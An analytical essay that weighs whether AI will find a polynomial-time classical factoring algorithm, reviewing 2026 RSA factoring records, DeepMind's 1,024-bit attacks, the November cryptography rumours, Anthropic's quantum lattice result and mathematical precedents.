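A program that passed would almost certainly contain a new idea. It might not run in polynomial time, because a method with the number field sieve's exponent of 1/3 and a much smaller constant could pass.

Some polynomial-time algorithms would fail Epoch AI's test. At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes n⁴ steps for an n-bit number could factor a number of about 1,150 bits in half an hour. No RSA challenge number that long has been factored so far, so the algorithm would pass easily. An algorithm that takes n⁵ steps could only manage about 280 bits in the same time, and existing programs factor numbers of that length in minutes. It would fail even though Hotz would be right about the mathematics. Epoch AI also warns that its wide margin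 for error could lead the verifier to reject notable improvements.

On 24 November 2026 Epoch AI still listed the problem as unsolved.

### What an unsuccessful search can show

Epoch AI's half-hour limit applies to the finished program. The search for an idea can take much longer, but it also has a budget because someone has to pay for it. A failure shows that a particular model did not find an algorithm with a particular amount of effort. How much this matters depends on how likely the search was to find an algorithm if one exists.

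Suppose someone gives a probability p that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and a probability q that a search would find it if it does. If the search fails, the probability that the algorithm exists falls to p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). If p is 20%, it falls to about 19% when q is 5%, and to about 11% when q is 50%. These numbers are only illustrations, but for a search consisting of a repository with 16 commits, q is surely closer to 5% than to 50%.

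The results of October 2026 are a reason to give little weight to short searches that find nothing. Anthropic's model produced 14 million tokens while finding its 3-SAT algorithm, and an agent limited to far fewer might have failed. Failures also become weaker evidence as new tools appear. Rousseau reported a theorem on deterministic factoring, and an attempt to prove it a month earlier would have lacked the main tool.

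The lack of success counts against Hotz's most optimistic claim, that the algorithm is "just a few models away". If existing methods had missed something simple that fits into 500 lines of Python, a test with an automatic verifier would be a good way for AI to find it. Several generations of models have appeared since March, and the problem is still open, though that doesn't show how much the strongest models have been used on it.

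### The RSA-260 and RSA-896 records

In 1991 RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered cash prizes for factoring them. The contest ended long ago, but people still try to factor the numbers. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, warns that the names are confusing because some give the number's length in decimal digits and others in bits. RSA-260 has 260 digits, or 862 bits, while RSA-896 has 896 bits, or 270 digits. RSA-270 is a different number, with 895 bits. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that monitors attacks on RSA, lists it as also factored in 2026.

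The previous record was RSA-250, factored in February 2020. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, reports that the computation took tens of thousands of machines a few months, or about 2,700 core-years. A core-year is one processor core running for a year.

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a prime factor of RSA-260 on X. He said only that he had used "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu had apparently not used AI and had presumably tried primes at random. Random trials could not have worked, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits.

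Lu published a technical account six days later, which kjfriedo summarises in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* on the Czech site Root.cz. Lu used the number field sieve, running a heavily optimised version of the open-source program that had factored RSA-250. He moved the most demanding parts to GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. The job took about 4,900 GPU-days, including 3,813 for sieving, the search for useful smooth numbers. Lu valued the computing at about $414,000. The main computation took about two weeks because many GPUs worked in parallel.

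Cognition's Devin coding agents helped write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the computation. Lu estimates that sieving became about ten times cheaper than with the best previously public methods. He stresses that he had no new mathematical attack on RSA.

On 19 September, 16 days after the first record, Stephen Weis of Anthropic set the second by factoring RSA-896 "with Claude" (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. According to Ivezic, the GPUs would otherwise have been idle. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) says instead that Claude coordinated the computing capacity, but agrees that Claude did not discover a new algorithm.

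In both cases, AI helped with programming or organisation, and the algorithm was the existing number field sieve. The table adds two earlier records from a talk by Thomé (2024), a member of the team that factored RSA-250. His figure for RSA-250 is slightly higher than Schneier's.

| Number | Bits | Date | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | about 1,500 core-years |
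| RSA-240 | 795 | November 2019 | about 1,000 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 to 2,900 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | about 13 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

A GPU does far more work in a year than a processor core, so the last two rows are not comparable with the others. Cores have also become faster since 2009, which is partly why RSA-240 took fewer core-years than the shorter RSA-768. The computation required was already falling before AI agents were used.

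### Why the records are weak evidence about polynomial time

The two September records are close enough in time and method for a rough comparison of how the running time grows. RSA-896 is 34 bits longer than RSA-260. The formula for the number field sieve predicts about 2.6 times as much work for it, whereas an n³ algorithm would need only 12% more. Weis used about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as Lu, which fits the sieve much better than n³. This is not a proper measurement, because their GPUs and code may have differed.

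The 2020 record also fits. Thomé told Scientific American that he expected factoring RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250, and the formula again gives about 2.6. He called Lu's result "certainly feasible" before anyone outside Cognition knew how Lu had done it.

Using the same formula, *Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048 is 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than RSA-896. Cook, who uses a different approximation, estimates that it takes roughly 10^10 times as much effort as RSA-260, so these estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten or so. If the first is right, Weis's 30 GPU-years would become about a trillion, which would cost around 30 quadrillion dollars at the prices Lu used.

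Lu's tenfold reduction in sieving work was large for a program that experts had been improving for years. But engineers would need more than ten further tenfold reductions, across the whole computation, to factor RSA-2048 with as little work as RSA-896 took. With an n³ algorithm, RSA-2048 would take only about twelve times as much work as RSA-896. Better code and more GPUs speed up factoring by some factor at every length, but they don't change how fast the work grows with length.

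If somebody factored RSA-2048 on classical computers next year, the jump would be too big for any plausible amount of engineering to explain, and the obvious explanation would be a new algorithm. That algorithm still might not run in polynomial time.

The best argument Hotz could draw from the records is that AI agents have become useful for the engineering work of factoring, and can help even hobbyists with it. In *quadratic sieve*, Lawrence describes using OpenAI's Codex to implement that algorithm on an Nvidia RTX 3050, a consumer graphics card, to see how large a number it could factor in about a minute. Such agents could speed up the search for a better algorithm by letting people test new ideas sooner, but a person or a model would still have to come up with the ideas.

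### Google DeepMind's attacks on 1,024-bit keys

Google DeepMind's results from early November 2026 go further than the September records because its AI agents found new ways to save work. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge 1,024-bit RSA signatures and factor the keys with less work. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) also reports that the agents worked under human guidance. Keys of this length are obsolete, since the recommended minimum is now 2,048 bits, but some old systems still use them.

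Forging a signature differs from factoring because a forger may be able to get a valid signature on a document the owner never signed without learning the two primes or the secret exponent d. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* describes a separate attack of this kind, based on research from 2007, which forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key using 1,380 core-years of computing. The attack works only on signatures without the formatting or padding that real systems normally add. It is somewhat faster than factoring, but it takes subexponential time, not polynomial time.

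DeepMind's forgery result is therefore evidence about the security of RSA signatures, not directly about how hard factoring is. It doesn't make forgery easy, either. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, mentions four billion queries for a single forgery.

The factoring result is closer to what Hotz predicted, since AI helped to find a better way of factoring. But the improvement is small compared with the polynomial-time algorithm he predicted. Antipov reports that DeepMind cut computing costs by a factor of 3.5. That saving could matter to an attacker with a large budget who wants to factor a 1,024-bit key, because the number field sieve formula implies that such a key is only about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896.

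A 2,048-bit key is about a billion times harder again to factor, and DeepMind says keys of this length or longer remain safe. Even if the whole 3.5-fold saving applied to factoring and carried over to 2,048-bit keys, factoring one would be about as hard as factoring a key 75 bits shorter was before.

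## The November 2026 rumours of a secret factoring algorithm

In the last week of November 2026, a rumour spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had secretly found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for classical computers. If either had, Hotz's prediction would already have come true. Both companies had unpublished discoveries in cryptography, and some are still secret, but nobody has shown that any of them is about factoring.

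### From a private briefing to a public rumour

On 16 November Anthropic privately briefed several cryptographers on mathematical results about lattices, not factoring. The cryptographers later confirmed the briefing in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which they published as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Recht says the briefing took place at a conference at MIT and that people from the cryptocurrency business were there too.

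Talk of a breakthrough began at about the same time. Around 25 November, Andrew Curran, who follows AI research closely, said that rumours about both companies had been circulating for about ten days, according to BigGo Finance.

Scott Aaronson then made the rumours public on his blog, in a post whose title is one expletive repeated four times. He wrote that several reliable sources had made him "virtually certain" that the AI companies were "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptography. According to Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), he also predicted that some of the algorithms would break systems now in use. Recht dates the post to Thanksgiving, 26 November, but it must have appeared by the evening of the 25th, when The Defiant published an article about it.

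Aaronson was also suspicious because OpenAI's October results covered many areas of mathematics and theoretical computer science but included no cryptography. He had heard that AI companies were quietly testing whether their models could break important cryptographic systems.

Aaronson's sentence about bombshells doesn't mention factoring, but BigGo Finance reported that he had said OpenAI or Anthropic might have a polynomial-time classical factoring method, and that he could not confirm any details. On 25 November, The Defiant described him in a headline as qualifying the factoring rumours. Two days later, EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reported that he had rejected the claim that an AI company had a practical method of this kind. Zvi thinks much of the early talk came from misreading Aaronson.

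Many people repeated the claim without these qualifications. Recht says someone posted on Friday 27 November that an AI company had reportedly cracked 2,048-bit RSA. On Saturday the Guardian reported that the "bombshell" discoveries could cause global chaos, and on Sunday Elon Musk endorsed the RSA rumour. MIT Technology Review was more careful. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026), the magazine thought AI's recent mathematical results made the rumours somewhat credible, but thought it was too early to assess the threat.

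Charles Guillemet of Ledger said that Google's new AI-written papers, two of which are about factoring, were very likely the origin of the rumour. The papers can't be the whole explanation, because Google uploaded them on 25 November, when the talk was already about ten days old, and Aaronson's remark was about OpenAI and Anthropic. But they may well explain how a vague remark about cryptography became a specific claim about factoring.

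### What Anthropic published on 30 November

The title of Anthropic's main paper came out before the paper did. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had been at the briefing, posted a cryptographic hash of the title. A hash is easy to calculate from a text but hard to turn back into it, so Hoskinson could later prove that he had known the title without revealing it in advance. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) describes with amusement how Michael DeBono had the AI models Gemini and Fable guess plausible titles until one matched the hash.

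The paper gives a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The algorithm would not fulfil Hotz's prediction even if it were practical, because it doesn't factor numbers, run on a classical computer or reach polynomial time.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions. If the description of the grid uses only long, awkward steps, finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard. Many post-quantum systems, which are meant to stay secure even against a large quantum computer, rely on the difficulty of problems like this.

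An arbitrary lattice takes many numbers to describe, which makes keys long. Designers therefore often use structured lattices, in which a few numbers determine the rest. For example, the row (a, b, c, d) can produce the next row, (−d, a, b, c), by moving the last number to the front and changing its sign. Repeating this gives four rows, so four numbers describe a block of sixteen. With rows of 256 numbers, as in the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards, 256 numbers describe a block of 65,536.

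This shifting rule comes from number systems called power-of-two cyclotomic rings. The simplest one adds i, the square root of −1, to the whole numbers, as in the example for the number field sieve. Anthropic's algorithm exploits this structure. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical earlier attacks ignored it and treated structured lattices like any others.

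For a fixed number of blocks, called the rank, the running time grows like n^O(log n), where n is now the length of a row. The formula leaves out large constants and the effect of the rank. Ignoring these and taking it as exactly n^(log₂ n) would give an alarmingly low 2^64 steps for rows of 256. CIRG, which used AI models to help estimate how many operations an attack would need, found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to attack the smallest versions of the standards.

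The higher security levels of ML-KEM and ML-DSA add more blocks and keep the row length at 256. That is bad for the attacker, because the running time rises very steeply with the rank. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which Aaronson calls this the most important new information. Before the paper came out, Aaronson had written that some of the main post-quantum systems were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". In the update, he said the effect on them might depend strongly on whether someone can improve how the algorithm handles the rank.

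CIRG expects improvements soon, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the work needed to attack real systems. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less work than Anthropic's algorithm needs. It also advises choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining systems that rely on different mathematics. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that issued ML-KEM and ML-DSA, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. But Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two of them, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes.

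### What the lattice result means for Hotz's argument

Hotz thinks AI will find a fast factoring algorithm by making better use of structure. The lattice result gives this general idea some support. Anthropic's AI found a much faster quantum algorithm for structured lattices, and the company reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured ones. CIRG attributes the speed-up to the algebraic structure.

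But the lattice problem is different from factoring. The repeating pattern in these lattices, which designers added to save space, was always a possible weakness, and RSA keys have no such added pattern.

The result also fits badly with Hotz's belief that P = BQP. Anthropic reported no improvement in *classical* attacks on mainstream lattice systems, structured or not. So far, the AI's discovery is another case where structure helps a quantum computer far more than a classical one. CIRG mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these are only slightly subexponential.

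### Recht's criticism and Aaronson's defence

On 1 December Recht, a computer scientist, accused AI companies, cryptocurrency promoters and theoretical computer scientists of spreading irresponsible rumours. He called the lattice paper a "total nothing result", because its algorithm needs a quantum computer larger than the universe and, in his view, quantum computers don't exist. He thought Anthropic had no reason to keep the papers secret, and argued that the company and its cryptographer friends let a needless panic develop by holding them back after the briefing.

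Aaronson had defended himself the day before. He wrote that readers had asked him directly what he knew, and that his only crime was refusing to lie to them. He compared his position to hearing meowing from a closed bag and being almost certain that there was a cat inside. He had also heard rumours that the bag held venomous snakes and live Ebola, which he could neither dismiss nor properly assess. The lattice paper's title was public by then, though the paper was not. He took this as proof that he had told the truth, and invited his critics to apologise.

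The defence is fair about the factoring rumour, since others made Aaronson's remark more specific than it was. It is weaker about the remark itself, because Recht quotes the sentence about bombshells as part of the original post, which suggests that Aaronson volunteered at least that much. A well-known expert who announces a secret "bombshell" in cryptography but can't say what it is should also expect people to imagine the worst.

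The two men agree more than their tone suggests. Aaronson, too, wrote that he didn't understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumours started. Both wrote as if the lattice paper were the main secret, although Aaronson allowed that there might be others.

### The discoveries that are still secret

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two assessments, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

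Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had made the discoveries. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name the affected systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

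Within days, this news made part of Recht's criticism out of date. He had presented the lattice paper as "the actual result" behind the rumours, but the companies also had findings about systems already in use, much as Aaronson had said. Recht's objection to the RSA claim still stands, because nobody has confirmed that claim.

The secret findings could in principle include a factoring algorithm, because RSA is one of the older systems that post-quantum standards are meant to replace, and a fast factoring algorithm would be a weakness in its underlying mathematics. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects statements from informed people, including Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince said that Cloudflare had been briefed, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected. He was advising people on what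 to prepare for, so his statement doesn't establish which system has the weakness.

The more specific clues point to elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA guidance that the discovery may be a classical attack on common 256-bit curves. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of these curves, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers call a curve broken when an attack is clearly faster than the best one known. For P-256, the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps, so even a clearly faster one may be far too slow to use in practice. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites the Financial Times for the claim that the discovery does not affect RSA.

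The NSA's advice is also evidence against a practical factoring algorithm. Wang quotes its instruction to organisations that cannot yet use post-quantum systems, which is to use the strongest approved older ones. The NSA refers them to a list, first issued in 2015, that includes RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. By the formula for the number field sieve, a 3,072-bit key is about four million times harder to factor than a 2,048-bit key. With an n³ algorithm, it would be only about 3.4 times harder. If the NSA knew of such an algorithm, it would have little reason to recommend longer keys that offer almost no extra protection, unless it wanted to hide the discovery. The advice doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that is too slow to use.

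An attack on elliptic curves would be an important AI discovery, but it would not fulfil Hotz's prediction, because nobody knows how to turn a fast method for these curves into one for factoring.

### How much the rumours are worth as evidence

Some of the people who spread the rumours knew much more than others. The cryptographers at the briefing had seen the lattice results themselves. Aaronson was passing on what others had told him, and admitted that he could not trace the source of many of the rumours. Nothing indicates that Musk or the people who wrote about RSA-2048 on X had any direct knowledge.

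Aaronson's "multiple reliable sources" also may not have been independent of each other. If they all attended the same briefing, or heard about it from the same colleague, they amount to one source. His claim had a better basis if some of them knew about the findings that the companies later confirmed, but he has not said who they were.

Aaronson has a good general record as a sceptic. In *Before we start on quantum*, Aaronson (2026) compared himself to someone who tells people every week for twenty years that he has seen no wolf, and is then accused of crying wolf when he finally points to one. The wolf stood for quantum computers that can break codes. He earned his reputation largely by judging arguments and experiments he could examine, but in November he had no paper to judge and couldn't use his expertise to determine whether a factoring algorithm existed.

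The rumour could easily have arisen without a secret factoring algorithm. There was a confidential briefing about one kind of cryptography, there were secret findings about another, and Google had just released two papers on factoring. With so many other likely causes, the rumour is weak evidence for an algorithm. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thought there was a 2% chance that a company had a secret polynomial-time factoring algorithm. If the chance of such a rumour was 90% with the algorithm and 60% without it, hearing the rumour should raise the 2% only to about 3%.

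The lack of confirmation is weak evidence against the rumours. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But Soghoian's understanding is that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret, so outside experts may have little information. Secrecy could also increase, because the NSA is considering sweeping limits on AI companies' cryptography research, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

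CIRG has asked AI companies to share which systems they tried to attack, which ones resisted and how much effort they spent. Neither company has published the information that would be most useful for judging Hotz's prediction, which is how much work the strongest models have done on finding faster ways to factor numbers.

### Earlier claims and the test they failed

Factoring has a history of dramatic claims. In March 2021 Claus-Peter Schnorr, a distinguished German cryptographer then aged 78, released a paper whose abstract included the sentence "This destroyes the RSA cryptosystem". He tried to speed up the search for useful smooth numbers by turning it into a problem about short steps in a lattice. Some people at first suspected that the paper was a fake (Wong, 2021, *"This destroyes the RSA cryptosystem"*), but colleagues confirmed that Schnorr had written it.

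Researchers quickly discredited the claim. Léo Ducas, a lattice specialist, tried to implement the method and could not make it work as promised. Daniel Shiu pointed out an error in the paper, and Geoffroy Couteau reported that several leading experts had judged it incorrect in anonymous reviews.

A cryptographer posting as Sweis, apparently the Stephen Weis who later factored RSA-896, proposed a simpler test: factoring RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number that was still unfactored. If Schnorr's figures were right, the method should have been able to set new records. RSA-260 stayed unfactored for another five and a half years, until Eric Lu factored it with the ordinary number field sieve.

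The "JVG algorithm" of March 2026, which its authors named after themselves, was a quantum method. News sites reported that it could break RSA-2048 with only 5,000 physical qubits. On 7 March, nine days before Hotz's post, Aaronson explained why it could not. Shor's algorithm calculates remainders for a huge number of exponents at once on a quantum computer. JVG calculated them one by one on a classical computer, then loaded them into the quantum computer. RSA-2048 would require more than 2^2048 remainders, so both steps would take exponential time.

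Such a method can still look good on small numbers. A reader commenting on *possible new result in quantum factorization* (2026) pointed out that the largest number in the JVG tests was 1363, which is 29 × 47. Trial division finds the smaller factor after trying ten primes.

A large challenge number is a much better test because nobody who takes it knows the factors in advance, and anyone can check the answer with one multiplication, without understanding or even seeing the method. One reader of Wong's post objected that people should study the idea first instead of asking for a demonstration. That is reasonable for a theorem about running time, since a polynomial-time algorithm might be too slow to factor any challenge number. But someone who says RSA is already destroyed is making a practical claim and should be able to demonstrate it.

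Anyone with a practical polynomial-time algorithm could have confirmed the RSA rumour in November by posting the two prime factors of RSA-2048. They could have done so without revealing how the algorithm worked, much as Hoskinson used a hash to prove that he knew a title. Nobody posted the factors, but a company that wanted to keep its algorithm secret would have had good reason not to. The lack of factors is therefore more reason to doubt the people who said that RSA had been broken than to doubt that an algorithm exists.

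## Whether past breakthroughs make this one likely

Hotz has no polynomial-time factoring algorithm to show, so his case depends heavily on precedent. In his geohot post he cites one, the 2002 proof that PRIMES is in P, and he expects AI to shorten the wait for a similar result on factoring. That precedent is a poor match. AI's record since the post is more impressive, but it includes proofs that fast methods do not exist for some problems.

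### What the 2002 proof settled

Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena, of the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, found the first primality test that runs in polynomial time, uses no randomness, relies on no unproved assumption and is never wrong.

Their test starts from the fact that the inner coefficients of (x + 1)^N, those between the first and the last, are all multiples of N exactly when N is prime. For N = 5 the coefficients are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1, and the inner ones are all multiples of 5. For N = 4 they are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, and 6 is not a multiple of 4. A large N has far too many inner coefficients to check, since there are N − 1 of them. The three mathematicians therefore shortened the polynomial by treating x^r as 1 for a suitable small r, which leaves only r coefficients. A composite number might pass one of these shortened checks. But they proved that if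 the check is repeated with x + 2, x + 3 and so on, a polynomial number of times, the only composites that can pass all of them are of kinds that are easy to recognise.

The first version of the AKS primality test took roughly n^12 steps for an n-bit number, and Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance later found a variant that takes roughly n^6. Hardly anyone uses either to find primes for RSA keys, because much faster tests have existed since the 1970s.

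Those tests build on Fermat's rule that if N is prime and a is not a multiple of N, then a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For example, 2^14 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so 15 can't be prime. Some composites, such as 561, pass this simple test. In the mid-1970s Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen devised a stricter one that uses randomly chosen values of a. In their paper, RSA's inventors recommended it for finding the primes in a key. In Michael Rabin's later test, a composite number has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing twenty rounds is below one in a trillion.

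Gary Miller had meanwhile shown how to do without the randomness if a form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. In that case, trying every a up to 2(ln N)² always exposes a composite N. For a 2,048-bit N, that means about four million values. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, credits Anthropic with a proof of the generalised hypothesis in November 2026, so Miller's test no longer needs an assumption. It is also faster than the 2002 test, at roughly n^4 steps. Between 1976 and 2002, therefore, the algorithm already existed but a proof was missing.

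| | Primality testing before 2002 | Factoring in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short proofs for both answers | yes, since 1975 | yes |
| Fast enough in practice for RSA-sized numbers | yes, since the 1970s | no published method |
| Polynomial time with randomness | yes, since the 1970s | no published method |
| Polynomial time under the generalised Riemann hypothesis | yes, since 1976 | no published method |

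Only the first row matches. A deeper difference is that a test can prove a number is composite without finding its factors, as the calculation for 15 did. Fast tests have identified composite numbers this way for half a century, but none has led to a fast method for finding the factors.

### A better precedent than PRIMES

Recht, who attacked the November rumours, still thinks it strange that factoring is hard. In *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* (2026), he observes that problems with short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers (those in both NP and coNP) tend to turn out easy. He considers it plausible that all of them are in P, which would put factoring in P too.

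Much of Recht's experience comes from optimisation. A 28-mile route to the airport proves that there is a route under 30 miles. Proving that no such route exists is usually harder, but many problems have a second, "dual" problem whose solutions give lower bounds. If the best lower bound equals the optimum, both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs, and specialists have often been able to use this to find a fast algorithm. Recht says that a few optimisation problems from game theory were exceptions until an OpenAI result of 24 November showed that they can be solved in polynomial time. He now knows of only three problems that have short proofs for both answers but no known efficient algorithm: factoring, discrete logarithms, and deciding whether a tangled loop of string is really knotted.

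Hotz would have done better to cite this pattern than PRIMES alone. But the three problems on the list are there because they have so far resisted attempts to find a polynomial-time algorithm. Cryptographers built systems on factoring and discrete logarithms because of that resistance, so the successes with other problems may be weak evidence about these two. The list would also be longer if it included approximate versions of lattice problems, some of which have short proofs for both yes and no answers when the answer is guaranteed not to be borderline.

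Another reservation is that linear programming, primality testing and graph isomorphism were all easy in practice well before their theoretical breakthroughs, whereas factoring the numbers in RSA keys is not. For example, Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints, is in P, but George Dantzig's simplex method had been solving large practical cases since the late 1940s.

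### AI's record in 2026

A month before Hotz's post, AI's record in research mathematics looked modest. *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) described a challenge in which experts set ten problems and gave participants a week to solve them with AI. OpenAI, academic researchers and amateurs took part. Howlett's immediate conclusion was that AI was not about to replace mathematicians.

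That assessment was soon out of date. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. That conjecture concerns when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed by another such system. OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August and hundreds of papers on 6 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and running to millions of lines of Lean.

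One of the August results concerned quantum parallel repetition, the question of how quickly the chance of winning falls when cooperating players who share entangled particles must play many copies of a game at once. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls working on this problem for a couple of years in graduate school. He had not heard of the Jacobian conjecture until it was resolved, but he cared deeply about several of the August problems.

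Hotz was right to expect far more of AI than the February test suggested. But AI's record is mainly evidence about whether AI would find a polynomial-time factoring algorithm if one exists, not whether one exists. Someone who gives a 20% chance that the algorithm exists and a 10% chance that AI would then find it should give the prediction a 2% chance. If AI's successes persuade that person to raise the second figure to 80%, the prediction's chance rises to 16%. It can't exceed 20% unless the person also finds reason to think the algorithm is more likely to exist.

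For most of the famous problems AI has settled, either a proof or a disproof would have been a success. AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, but a proof would have been just as welcome. Hotz's prediction can come true only if a polynomial-time factoring algorithm exists.

AI's new algorithms are a closer comparison, though some are bigger advances than others. Aaronson reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to find a linear-time method that uses no randomness for the minimum spanning tree problem, the problem of finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. They credit the AI with the main ideas. This was a major open problem, and Aaronson's wife, Dana, had spent roughly two years on it. But like the 2002 primality test, the new algorithm closed a small remaining gap. The best earlier method without randomness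 was slower than linear only by a factor that stays below 5 for any network that could ever occur, and a linear-time method with randomness already existed.

Matrix multiplication is a more favorable precedent for Hotz's prediction. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 1990 it was 2.376. Over the next 34 years people reduced it only to 2.371. In October 2026 an OpenAI algorithm lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. Within a day of the announcement, Shpilka (2026) published a human-written account of the method, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The decades of slow progress by experts did not show that the known methods were close to the best possible. But matrix multiplication already had a polynomial-time algorithm, whereas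 Hotz's prediction requires finding one for factoring.

### AI has also proved limits

In their 2023 post *Things We Did Not Know How to Compute*, Dick Lipton and Ken Regan concluded that AI would necessarily work "in favor of better algorithms and not proofs of lower bounds". A proof of a lower bound shows that every method of some kind needs at least a certain amount of work. If they had been right, AI could have surprised people only by finding better algorithms, which is the kind of surprise Hotz hopes for.

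This was already doubtful by August 2026. Of OpenAI's ten results that month, Aaronson was most excited about a lower bound for arithmetic circuits, which are calculations made up of additions and multiplications.

A far more important one followed on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. It compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of products that take one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10^18 of these products.

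The minus signs let a program compute the determinant in about n³ operations by simplifying the table step by step. This doesn't work for the permanent. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Anthropic proved that an arithmetic circuit for the permanent of an n × n table needs at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c, which eventually exceeds every polynomial. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

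These bounds are weak for tables of ordinary size. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, Anthropic's bound would exceed n³ only once n passed about 134 million. The best known method takes around 2^n operations, so the minimum number needed could lie anywhere in a huge range. But the theorem rules out every polynomial-size arithmetic circuit, including those nobody has thought of.

The next day OpenAI released a proof that its exponent for matrix multiplication, 9/4, can't be lowered. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page preprint, part of which a computer has checked. Many specialists had believed the exponent could be brought down to 2, so that multiplying two tables would take hardly longer than writing them out. For square tables with a thousand rows, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 2 means a million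 steps and an exponent of 9/4 means about 5.6 million.

This counts against the argument that an easy-looking problem must have a fast algorithm. The experts who conjectured the Exponential Time Hypothesis overestimated the difficulty of 3-SAT, while those who expected matrix multiplication to have an exponent of 2 underestimated its difficulty. AI corrected both beliefs within a month. Because these errors went in opposite directions, they give no reason to think factoring is easier than experts believe.

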